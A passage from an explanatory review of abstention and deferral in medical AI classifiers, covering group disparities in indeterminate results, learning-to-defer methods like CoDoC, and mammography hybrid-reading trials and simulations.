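With the strict filter, no malignant nodule got a "no biopsy" suggestion. But only six images got that suggestion, and six correct answers are compatible with a true error rate of up to 39%. Of the 378 benign nodules, 350 went to a radiologist. Sending every image to a radiologist, without any software, would also have missed no cancer at this stage. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) describes the general design problem as keeping a system safe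 without deferring so many cases that it becomes unusable.

The generalized risk under the strict filter, 3.6%, is almost the same as the 3.2% on the original images, but only because the system gave so few answers. It answered 100 images and got 22 of them wrong.

The original filter gave more answers, but they were worse. Its selective risk of 36.6% is higher than the 33.2% error rate when the networks classified every image, so the images it kept were no safer to classify than the ones it sent to review. All 83 of its errors were suggestions to biopsy benign nodules. Loosening the first filter further, to let 90% of the original images pass, raised the share sent to review from 63% to 74%. This happened because the researchers had set the probability limits separately for each filter, and it means a clinic couldn't have predicted its workload from the filter's setting.

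The two collections differed in their source, their share of cancers and the way the researchers cropped the nodules, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences. Recalibrating on local images might reduce the average calibration error, which rose from 1.4% to 19.0%. But the AUC for telling malignant from benign nodules also fell, from 0.94 to 0.79, and rescaling the probabilities wouldn't restore it.

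Abstention limited the harm under the strict filter because the networks disagreed more on the unfamiliar images. That doesn't always happen. When Rabanser and Papernot tested a cancer detector on CAMELYON-17 slides from a different hospital, its gap to the perfect ordering grew, and it made more of its errors with high confidence. A method chosen on familiar data can also do badly on unfamiliar data. In the detailed results of Traub and colleagues, one method tied for the best AUGRC, 0.003, on slides like those in training, but scored 0.124 on slides from elsewhere and dropped to eleventh of 13. The plain probability of the likelier answer went from joint ninth to joint second, although its AUGRC also worsened, from 0.008 to 0.091.

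## Which patients end up without an answer

Coverage and selective risk are averages over everyone tested. A model that answers for 80% of patients may answer for 90% of one group and only 60% of another. Its answers may also be reliable for one group but not for another. A grey zone can cause either problem without the other, so researchers have to check for both.

### The Alzheimer's blood test by sex, race and diagnosis

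The Lumipulse blood test left 98 of 499 patients without an answer, and the FDA's summary breaks the results down by group. The last column of the table counts positive results in people without amyloid and negative results in people with it.

| Group | Patients | Indeterminate | Wrong answers among decided patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 259 | 41 (15.8%) | 13 of 218 (6.0%) |
| Men | 240 | 57 (23.8%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
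| White | 423 | 79 (18.7%) | 19 of 344 (5.5%) |
| African American | 60 | 15 (25.0%) | 3 of 45 (6.7%) |
| Asian and other | 16 | 4 (25.0%) | 1 of 12 (8.3%) |
| Alzheimer's disease | 290 | 57 (19.7%) | 15 of 233 (6.4%) |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 154 | 24 (15.6%) | 7 of 130 (5.4%) |
| Subjective cognitive decline | 49 | 16 (32.7%) | 1 of 33 (3.0%) |

People with subjective cognitive decline notice their memory getting worse but score normally on cognitive tests. A third of them got no answer, the highest rate in the table. P-tau217 rises as the disease develops, so people at an early stage might well have intermediate ratios. But the group had only 49 people, so the true rate could be from about 21% to 47%.

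The difference between African American and White patients is even less certain. If 11 of the 60 African American patients had received indeterminate results instead of 15, their rate would have been 18.3%, almost the same as for White patients. The data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5 percentage points lower than that of White patients to 18 points higher. The FDA warns that the figures for Asian and other patients are highly uncertain.

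The difference between men and women is based on much larger groups, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, in only about 1 in 40 comparisons. However, the FDA split the same 499 patients in five ways, which makes it more likely that at least one split would show such a gap by chance.

Among patients who got an answer, the error rate was between 5% and 7% in all the larger groups. As far as these numbers show, the test left patients in some groups without an answer more often, but the answers it gave were about equally reliable for all groups.

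Unequal rates don't by themselves mean a test is flawed. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, prove that a single confidence threshold gives all groups the same coverage at every setting only if confidence has the same distribution in each group. Medical scores rarely meet that condition. In the Lumipulse study, 29% of patients aged 52 to 65 had amyloid, compared with 65% of those over 80. If a model's probabilities are calibrated within each age group, they must average 29% in the younger group and 65% in the older one. The two distributions then differ, so at least some grey zones will contain a larger share of one group than of the other.

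Scarce data can be another cause. A model trained on few patients from a group has less evidence about them, and *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) warns that abstention based on confidence affects small subgroups more. More data from the group could reduce this inequality, but it wouldn't remove a difference due to prevalence.

### When average accuracy rises and one group's falls

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained models on five large datasets and gradually raised the confidence a model needed to give an answer. One dataset contained 156,848 chest X-rays, which the model had to check for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Doctors often drain the fluid through a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube,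 and these patients matter most because they may still be undiagnosed.

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models answered fewer cases, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy gained less or lost accuracy. On a language task, answering only half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On the chest X-rays, the worst group's accuracy rose at first and then fell. On photographs of faces, it fell as the models answered fewer cases.

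The cause is confident errors. Suppose a model reads X-rays from 1,000 patients, and the 200 in group B have fluid but no tube. For many of these 200, the missing tube affects the model's answer more than the fluid does, so the model is confident but wrong. For others, the fluid is just visible enough for the model to answer correctly, but with low confidence.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
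| Patients | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Confident answers, right | 588 | 90 | 678 |
| Confident answers, wrong | 12 | 60 | 72 |
| Unsure answers, right | 148 | 40 | 188 |
| Unsure answers, wrong | 52 | 10 | 62 |
| Accuracy if all get an answer | 92% | 65% | 87% |
| Accuracy of confident answers only | 98% | 60% | 90% |

Withholding the uncertain answers leaves a quarter of each group undecided, so coverage is equal. Average accuracy rises from 87% to 90%, but accuracy in group B falls from 65% to 60%, because 40 of the answers withheld there were right and only 10 were wrong. A report that gave only the averages would hide this drop. Group B now has 60 of the 72 remaining errors, although it makes up only a fifth of the patients.

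To judge how unevenly the benefit falls across groups, Jones and colleagues compare the models with an imaginary rule that keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them at random, regardless of group. In the example, this rule would keep 678 of the 866 right answers and 72 of the 134 wrong ones, and group B's accuracy would be about 73% instead of 60%. On all five datasets, the worst group did worse under the real models than it would under this rule.

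They also work out when abstention helps. Give each answer a number equal to its confidence, positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. If these numbers follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then at confidence *c*

right answers / wrong answers = e^(2μ*c*/σ²)

When more than half of a group's answers are right, μ is positive and the ratio improves as confidence rises. Otherwise, if fewer than half are right, μ is negative and the most confident answers are the worst. Group B is an exception, because its accuracy starts at 65% but still falls, as its confident errors make the curve lopsided. The worst group in the chest X-rays also started above 50% and had a long tail of confident errors.

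### Deferral among patients with serious eye disease

A similar loss can affect the patients with the most serious disease. *Not Just How Much, But Where* tested a model on 7,948 retinal photographs, 1,777 of which showed diabetic retinopathy severe enough to need treatment. If the model answered every case, it would grade 655 of those 1,777 as healthy or mild. The study then deferred the most uncertain 20% of photographs, using several measures of uncertainty.

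| Measure used to choose cases | Critical cases deferred | Critical cases missed, of those kept | Accuracy on all cases kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, every case answered | 0% | 36.9% | 79.4% |
| General uncertainty (entropy) | 42.1% | 40.1% | 84.2% |
| Disagreement (mutual information) | 33.4% | 33.9% | 83.8% |
| Uncertainty about critical grades | 27.2% | 30.2% | 82.7% |

Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over several grades. Deferring high-entropy cases gave the highest overall accuracy in the table, but the model missed a larger share of the critical cases it kept than it did with no deferral. It was often confident when it mistook serious disease for a healthy eye, so those errors tended to have low entropy and were not deferred.

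The measure aimed at critical grades runs the model 30 times with slightly different weights and calculates, for each grade,

uncertainty = variance of its probability / (2 × its average probability)

It then uses the higher value for the two critical grades. Dividing by the average matters because a rare grade's probability has little room to vary. If the average is 6%, its variance can't exceed 0.056, compared with 0.25 when the average is 50%. Two measures that target the same grades without this division missed 38% and 41% of the critical cases kept.

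The percentages imply about 410 missed cases with entropy and 390 with the aimed measure, so the lower miss rate doesn't mean that far fewer patients go undetected. The two measures differ more in which critical cases they send to a specialist. About a third of the critical cases deferred with entropy were ones the model would have missed, compared with more than half with the aimed measure. With the aimed measure, the model could therefore correctly refer about 900 critical patients by itself, instead of about 620.

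The advantage also depends on what varies between the 30 runs. When the study instead switched off random parts of a standard network in each run, the network missed 29.4% of the critical cases kept using entropy and 39.0% of those kept using the aimed measure. A developer therefore can't assume that a measure aimed at the dangerous class will reduce the share of dangerous cases missed.

### Ways to even out abstention

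Jones and colleagues suggest making the model equally accurate for all groups before adding a reject option. They retrained their models to minimize the error of whichever group was doing worst. Abstention then improved accuracy for every group, although results still fell slightly short of the imaginary rule on the chest X-rays and one other dataset. Retraining deals with the cause, but the developer must know each training patient's group. For patients with fluid but no tube, this means someone has to record which X-rays show a tube.

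Another remedy is to set separate limits for each group so that all groups have the same abstention rate, or any other rates the developer chooses. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, derive the limits that give the fewest errors among decided cases at the chosen rates. The grey zone then has a different centre and width for each group. To set it, the developer needs scores and group membership for a new sample of people, but not their diagnoses.

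The main objection to separate limits for each group is that two patients with the same risk may get different answers. With the costs used earlier, the best grey zone runs from 10% to 60%, so a patient at 65% should get a yes. Extending one group's zone to 70% to match another group's abstention rate would leave that patient without an answer, at an expected cost of 0.40 instead of 0.35. If a score of 65% corresponds to different actual risks in the two groups, the scores are miscalibrated, and recalibrating them by group is a more direct solution. Separate limits are easier to justify when a medical condition shifts the measurement itself, as kidney disease, anaemia and obesity may do for p-tau217.

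Separate limits for each group are also unreliable when the groups are small. Only 24 of the African American patients in the Lumipulse study had amyloid, so a lower limit set for 95% sensitivity in that group would depend on the one or two of them with the lowest ratios.

Equal abstention rates don't guarantee equal accuracy, as the chest X-ray example shows. Sahoo and colleagues point out that a developer can even out abstention by adding random noise to the confidence scores, but this makes the selection of which cases to answer less accurate. They therefore ask whether a proposed remedy does better than noise. They tested an alternative confidence measure on three image models. On photographs of birds, it reduced the largest shortfall in a group's coverage from 13–22 percentage points to 4–6, while the error rate among answered cases rose by about 2 points. On photographs of everyday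 objects, it didn't reduce the shortfall for one model, and it raised the error rate in the worst group by 5 to 7 points for all three.

Schreuder and Chzhen also require that the same share of decided cases in each group get a yes. This fits badly with a disease whose prevalence differs between groups, though it may suit loans or jobs. Of the 104 youngest Lumipulse patients, 30 had amyloid. If half of the 104 had to get a yes, at least 22 of those answers would be wrong. Of the 52 oldest, 34 had amyloid, and the same rule would miss at least 8 of those 34.

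A developer can also withhold answers that look unfair. The method in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) first looks for groups that a model treats differently from similar people. For each person in such a group, it compares the outcomes of the ten most similar people in a favoured group with those of the ten most similar people outside it. If the difference is too large, the method treats the answer as unfair and withholds it if the model's confidence was high, or reverses it if the confidence was low.

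They tested this on income and reoffending data, with 80% coverage. On the income data, one of their models was 78% accurate without abstention, 83% with ordinary abstention and 80% with the fairness check. Ordinary abstention reduced false negatives for white men but increased them for the other groups, leaving a gap of 40 percentage points between white men and black women. The fairness check halved the largest gap between groups. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of such methods, also found that ordinary abstention lowers the error rate without balancing outcomes between groups.

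In medicine, the comparison with similar people is harder to defend. A difference in income between equally qualified people suggests discrimination, but a difference in disease between men and women of the same age may be real. Reversing an answer is riskier still, because it changes a patient's diagnosis without any new information about that patient. A hospital could use the comparison only to select answers for review.

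### When an indeterminate result is a burden and when it protects

In *Unequal Uncertainty*, a study of lending and the prediction of reoffending under UK law, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) treat having a case left undecided as a disadvantage. When the prediction is uncertain, the person waits longer and the decision depends more on which official handles the case. They argue that if this happens more often to a protected group, such as women or an ethnic minority, it may be unlawful indirect discrimination unless the organization can show that abstaining is a proportionate way to reduce errors. They prefer to show the prediction with a warning that it is uncertain, although they acknowledge that decision-makers may rely on it too much or override it in biased ways.

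Schreuder and Chzhen see a possible benefit in the same situation. A developer could deliberately leave more cases from a disadvantaged group undecided so that a person reviews them. They warn users not to overlook the assumption that the reviewer is accurate and fair.

These views differ because they concern cases that differ in what the next step can show. A brain scan can show whether a patient has amyloid now, but a loan officer can't see whether an applicant will default, so sending the case to one may add little but delay. A warning label would also do little for Lumipulse patients in the grey zone, because their results barely change the probability of amyloid. Forcing an answer on them would spare them a scan or a lumbar puncture (drawing spinal fluid through a needle in the lower back), but would often give them the wrong diagnosis.

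Unless indeterminate results are followed up, the test finds amyloid less often in men than in women. Among people with amyloid, 32 of 124 men (26%) and 17 of 131 women (13%) had an indeterminate result. Without follow-up, the test finds 73% of men with amyloid and 84% of women with amyloid. If everyone in the grey zone gets an accurate scan, the figures rise to 99% for men and 97% for women, because only one man and four women with amyloid tested negative.

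Withholding an answer does more harm to a patient who lives far from a scanner or can't safely have a lumbar puncture, so that patient needs a narrower grey zone, whichever group they belong to. For an affected group as a whole, a scanner closer to home may help more than different grey-zone limits.

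## Sending uncertain cases to a clinician or a further test

When a model withholds an answer, the patient still needs one from somewhere else. It may come from a radiologist, a pair of radiologists or a second test, and all of them make mistakes too. The error rate that patients experience is that of the whole pathway:

pathway error = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × error rate of the next step on deferred cases

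The first product is the generalized risk. The second is missing from risk–coverage curves, which count a deferred case as neither right nor wrong.

### How a more accurate classifier can make a worse pathway

Suppose classifier A is right for 98% of the patients it decides and classifier B for 95%. A achieves its higher accuracy by deciding only 600 of 1,000 patients, while B decides 900. Each classifier sends its remaining patients to a clinician, who is wrong for 20% of them.

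| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients decided | 600 | 900 |
| Classifier's errors | 12 | 45 |
| Patients deferred | 400 | 100 |
| Clinician's errors | 80 | 20 |
| Errors in the whole pathway | 92 | 65 |

A's pathway makes 27 more errors than B's, even though A would do better in any comparison limited to decided cases. A sends 300 more patients to the clinician than B does, which prevents 33 classifier errors but adds 60 clinician errors. B's 100 deferred patients might be especially hard to classify, but even if the clinician were wrong about 40% of them, B's total would be 85 errors, still fewer than A's.

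If the clinician's error rate is the same for both groups of deferred patients, A instead has the better pathway when that rate is below 11%. The rate has to be measured on deferred cases, because a clinician who is wrong for 5% of all patients may be wrong for 20% of the deferred ones. In that case, a hospital that used 5% in the formula would wrongly choose A.

The same arithmetic applies when the next step is a test. The invented model with a grey zone defers 300 patients, 40 of whom are ill. If it had to classify them and every error counted the same, it would classify all 300 as healthy and make 40 errors. A second test with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% would miss 4 ill patients and give 26 false alarms, for a total of 30 errors. But the second test may also be less accurate for these patients. If its sensitivity and specificity among them were only 80%, it would miss 8 and give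 52 false alarms, making 60 errors compared with the model's 40. The test would still do less harm if a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, since 8 × 4 + 52 is 84, compared with 160 for classifying everyone as healthy.

### Deferring to whoever is likelier to be right

An ordinary grey zone defers the cases on which the model is least sure, without considering how well a clinician can judge them. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right about one patient and a 90% chance for another. A specialist has chances of 55% and 99% for the same patients, but has time to see only one. Deferring the first patient, as the grey zone would, leads to 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55 expected errors. Deferring the second leads to 0.40 + 0.01 = 0.41, because the specialist is more accurate than the model only for that patient, even though the model is already fairly confident there.

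Learning to defer is the name for methods that try to make the second choice. They aim to defer a case when

chance that the clinician is wrong + fee for the clinician's time < chance that the model is wrong

with the fee measured in errors. If the clinician were equally reliable on every case, this would be Chow's rule again, with the left-hand side as the abstention cost. The two approaches differ only if the clinician's reliability varies from case to case.

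To learn such a rule, a system needs training cases that include the clinician's answer as well as the correct one. For each case it calculates a probability of deferral, *s*, and training adjusts the system to reduce the average of

(1 − *s*) × model's error + *s* × (clinician's error + fee)

The classifier can be trained together with the deferral rule, so that training can focus on the patients the classifier will decide itself. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel developed this idea in a paper that first appeared in 2017. They wanted to improve fairness as well as accuracy, according to *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021). Training can't minimize a count of errors directly, so it minimizes a smoother substitute, and the best solution for the substitute may not be the best one for the errors themselves. In 2020, Hussein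 Mozannar and David Sontag addressed this problem by treating "defer" as one more possible answer and finding a substitute that is statistically consistent, meaning that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimizing it leads to the best rule.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) cites a growing body of deferral algorithms, including a healthcare system based on large language models, but notes that most evaluations are still simulations. Hospitals usually can't train a diagnostic product's classifier together with a deferral rule, because the product comes as a locked model that regulation or the maker's licence forbids them to retrain.

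CoDoC, a system built mainly at Google and DeepMind, decides when to defer to clinicians without changing the diagnostic model. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes how it learns from the model's score, the clinicians' answer and the true diagnosis for each past patient. For every score, it estimates whether the model or the clinicians are more likely to be right, with a setting for how much sensitivity matters relative to specificity. It then defers to the clinicians at the scores where they have the advantage.

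When the data include few ill patients, many pairs of limits fit the past cases equally well, and it is impossible to tell which will work on new ones. CoDoC therefore smooths the distributions of scores before comparing the model with the clinicians, which gives definite points where one starts to outperform the other.

A deferral rule based only on the score can't always help. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC with five commercial products that look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of them. For the other two, the researchers showed that no deferral rule based on the score could have significantly improved the results.

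Some newer medical systems work the same way. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes one that grades liver scarring. Radiologists were better than the deep learning model at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, but worse at recognising early scarring. A separate decision model chose between the two, which cut the number of scans radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%.

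### Simulations built from old readings

Most of the medical evidence comes from breast screening, where archives hold large numbers of mammograms along with the radiologists' original decisions. Researchers run the software on the old images and simulate a pathway that uses the software's answer when its confidence is high and the radiologist's recorded answer otherwise.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested this approach on German data. On mammograms from two screening sites that had supplied no training data, the software alone had a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3%, compared with 87.2% and 93.4% for a single radiologist. When the software decided only the cases it classified with high confidence and the radiologist decided the rest, sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points higher than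 the radiologist's alone, and specificity was 1.0 point higher. The software correctly cleared 63% of the examinations. A model that is less accurate than the clinician overall can therefore improve a pathway if it decides the cases on which it is more accurate.

That study included only cancers the screening programme had found at the time, so it could not show how the software would perform on cancers that both original radiologists had missed. Vara, which makes the software, funded the work.

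Dvijotham and colleagues simulated CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 British women. Two radiologists had read each mammogram, sometimes with a third opinion. At one setting, CoDoC raised specificity from 96.1% to 96.9%, or 8 fewer false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. Sensitivity was 68.3%, compared with 67.6% without CoDoC, and each woman's case needed 1.4 fewer human readings.

A simulation by Sarah Verboom and colleagues, published in *Radiology* in August 2025, used 41,469 Dutch screening examinations of 15,522 women, with 332 cancers found at screening and 34 that appeared between screening rounds. The software gave each examination a probability of cancer and a separate measure of uncertainty. If the uncertainty was above a limit, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual. Otherwise the software decided alone whether to recall the woman for more tests. The researchers set the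 limits for uncertainty and recall on half of the women and tested them on the other half.

According to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from the journal's publisher, radiologists still had to read 61.9% of the examinations under the hybrid strategy. The strategy recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 and found 6.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 when radiologists read everything. The uncertainty measure separated easier examinations from harder ones, as the software's AUC was 0.96 for results rated certain and 0.87 for those rated uncertain. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain result, so a radiologist would have read more of their mammograms.

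*AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that two alternatives did much worse. The software alone, set to find about as many cancers as the radiologists, would have recalled 52.8 women per 1,000, more than twice as many as the radiologists did. In the other alternative, the software cleared the examinations with the lowest scores and sent the rest to radiologists, who would have had to read 91.1% of all examinations to keep cancer detection up.

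The design of such simulations puts the second alternative at a disadvantage. If software may clear women but never recall them, and the radiologists' readings are fixed, the pathway can miss cancers that the radiologists found but can't detect any others. In Verboom's main pathway, the software could also recall women by itself, so it could make up for the cancers it missed. About 19% of the recalls, or 4.5 per 1,000 women, came from the software alone. Verboom acknowledges that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggests that radiologists could review the software's recalls as well.

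Her figures also depend on who reads the deferred examinations. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the figures would probably not apply exactly in the United States, where a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram. In the pathway formula, replacing two readers with one changes the error rate for deferred examinations, which in turn changes the best limits for the software.

Simulations on old records are also biased against recalls by software. If only the software would have flagged a woman, nobody recalled her or did a biopsy at the time, so the simulation counts the flag as a false alarm unless a cancer came to light later. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, name this as a limit of retrospective studies.

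### Mammograms that no radiologist read

In a prospective trial in Córdoba, Spain, radiologists read fewer than half of the mammograms. Software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and labelled those scoring 1 to 7 normal without human review. Two radiologists read those scoring 8 to 10 with the software's help. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the fullest account outside the journal.

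This sorts examinations by risk, not by uncertainty. The software classifies every examination below a single cut-off as negative. It never classifies one as positive, so radiologists receive the obvious cancers along with the doubtful cases. Verboom's method would have let the software classify the obvious cancers and sent radiologists only the doubtful cases.

All 31,301 women in the trial also had a standard double reading without AI, so each woman served as her own comparison:

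| | Standard double reading | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations read by radiologists | 31,301 | 11,384 (36.4%) |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

Cancer detection rose by 15.2% and recalls by 14.8%. The percentages imply about 220 more recalls for 30 more cancers. The trial allowed recalls to rise by at most 5%, so the AI strategy failed on that measure. Allegretto's news report, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, incorrectly states that recalls met the criterion. The increases came from ordinary digital mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, detection and recalls barely changed, while readings fell by 65.5%.

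The AI strategy found 54 cancers that standard reading missed, and it missed 24 that standard reading found. Eleven of those 24 were among the 19,917 examinations that no radiologist read, or about 1 in 1,800 of them. The other 13 were in examinations that two radiologists had read with the software's help, so on this count, leaving mammograms unread caused fewer than half of the 24 misses. But nobody yet knows how many cancers both strategies missed, and the paired design can't show which strategy would leave more cancers to appear between screening rounds.

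The Swedish randomised trial MASAI does have that result, but for a more cautious pathway in which one radiologist still read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* gives 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screening rounds, compared with 1.76 after standard double reading. This is encouraging for sorting by risk, but the trial didn't test having no reader at all.

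A simulation based on old readings would not have predicted the rise in recalls, because clearing some women while the readings stay fixed can only reduce the number recalled. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* used old readings of 122,969 Norwegian examinations and counted AI scores of 1 to 5 as negative. Estimated recalls fell from 3.2% to 2.6%, and cancers found at screening from 0.61% to 0.60%. In Córdoba the radiologists could read differently, and did. Standard readers recalled about 1,500 of the 31,301 women. Readers in the AI strategy recalled about 1,720, all from the 11,384 examinations they saw, so they must have recalled at least 220 more women from those examinations than the standard readers did.

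PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues, shows a similar contrast. It put Leibig's approach into routine use at 12 sites, with 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. The software labelled 56.7% of examinations "normal" and warned radiologists if they were about to clear one it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists still read every mammogram and could overrule the software either way. After statistical adjustment, they detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, a rise of 17.6%, and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

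PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to open each examination in the AI viewer, and they did so more often when the software had labelled the examination normal. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this bias by adjusting for the software's prediction and for the pair of readers.

They then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower. In the Córdoba trial, where examinations did go unread, recalls were 14.8% higher. The two studies used different software in different countries, so they don't contradict each other. But the German calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms just as they had when reading all of them.

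### Cases that are hard for people as well

Every simulation that uses old readings rests on the same assumption, which Leibig and colleagues state explicitly. They treated the software's confident answers as final and used the recorded readings for the other cases, so they did not have to model how people and AI affect one another.

One worry about deferral is that cases that are hard for a model may also be hard for people. Verboom told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations about which the software was uncertain. Her simulation accounts for these mistakes because it used the radiologists' actual readings of those examinations. A calculation that applied the radiologists' average accuracy to the deferred cases would overstate their accuracy on those cases.

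Bondi and colleagues measured the overlap using photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti, where the task was to say whether an animal was in the picture. They chose 80 photographs that a model had deferred, half of which it had classified correctly, and showed them to 198 people recruited online. Without seeing the model's prediction, people were right on 66.3% of the photographs the model had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had got wrong. Deferring the second group therefore corrected about half of the model's errors, which is about what guessing would achieve.

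Individual volunteers who had labelled the wider collection were right about 96% of the time. The experiment used different people and deliberately included many of the model's errors, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the volunteers' 4% error rate would have been far too low an estimate for the people reviewing the deferred photographs.

### What clinicians do when told that the model has deferred

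Knowing that a model has deferred can also affect a person's judgment. Bondi and colleagues varied the message next to each photograph. People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. The researchers suspect that people who saw this message assumed the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder.

When people saw the model's prediction without the note, their accuracy on photographs the model had got wrong dropped to 41.9%, compared with about 51% under the other three conditions. When the prediction was right, seeing it raised accuracy by only 5.1 points, because people already tended to agree with it on those photographs. For deferred cases, a hint that the model was unsure was therefore more useful than its prediction.

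Jabbour and colleagues ran the closest medical equivalent, with 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read nine real cases of acute respiratory failure, a sudden severe breathing problem. The patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of them or none, and each disease had its own treatment. Clinicians read the first three cases without AI. For the other six, a random half saw the AI's prediction for every disease. The other half saw only some of the predictions, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest.

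The researchers knew the true diagnoses and used them to withhold every wrong prediction, plus a few correct ones for realism. No real system could choose so well. The results for the diseases with withheld predictions were:

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

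Withholding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. If clinicians responded to a deferral as they do to having no AI, the last column would match the first. A simulation would use the no-AI rate of 31 missed treatments per 100 needed, but clinicians missed 42 after a deferral. The overall accuracy of 55% understates the harm, because delayed treatment is often the worse error in respiratory failure.

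Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have read "defers" as a sign that the disease was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Or the visible predictions may have drawn their attention away from the other diseases. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the AI withheld predictions. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had. The study was too small to test this difference, and the experienced group also included more physicians and older people, but the difference suggests that training might help.

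The 11-point difference in missed treatments is statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 31% to 53% for the last column. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to the difference from the first column, but it can't explain the difference between the two AI groups, which read their cases at the same stage. The clinicians also knew that their mistakes in an online survey wouldn't harm any patients, which may have affected their answers.

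The two experiments had different results on whether being told of a deferral helps. The wildlife task asked one question per picture, so a deferral left nothing else to look at. In the medical task, a clinician might see "pneumonia likely" next to two diseases with no prediction, and could easily stop there. A mammography programme that defers whole examinations is closer to the wildlife task, while a tool that reports on a dozen findings in one chest X-ray and gives no prediction for three is closer to the medical task.

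The label "normal" may have had the opposite effect, making radiologists less watchful. In PRAIM, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations labelled normal, or 13 per 100,000. In the control group, where the software made the same judgement but nobody saw it, radiologists found 25 among 107,164, or 23 per 100,000. However, these numbers are small and unadjusted, and the AI group recalled a slightly larger share of these women than the control group did.

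Clinicians can also overrule the software when it is right. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, AI replaced the second of two British readers, and 22 readers settled the cases that needed a further opinion. They correctly overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but also some of its recalls of women whose cancers were found only later. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes the study as an end-to-end comparison. A test of the AI alone would have counted those cancers as detected, even though the women were not recalled.

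### A pile with more cancers and fewer easy cases

Sorting by risk changes how common the disease is among the cases that clinicians see. In Córdoba, 241 of the 252 known cancers were in the 11,384 examinations that radiologists read. That is 21 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 8 per 1,000 among all the women. With Verboom's sorting by uncertainty, cancer was about as common in the deferred examinations (8.6 per 1,000) as in the others (9.8 per 1,000).

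A higher prevalence is a good reason to recall women more readily. Suppose a faint shadow has a likelihood ratio of 5. The chance of cancer is then 4% at a prevalence of 8 cancers per 1,000, and 10% at 21 per 1,000. A radiologist who recalls women above 5% should therefore recall for this shadow only in the second setting. But if the software gave the examination a high score because of the same shadow, the radiologist would be counting that evidence twice.

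This may be part of why recalls rose in Córdoba. The radiologists also had the software's help with each examination they read, and the trial can't separate the two effects. A trial in which some radiologists read the high-risk examinations without that help would separate them. *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* notes that Verboom's simulation could not capture changes in radiologists' behaviour under a new mix of cases.

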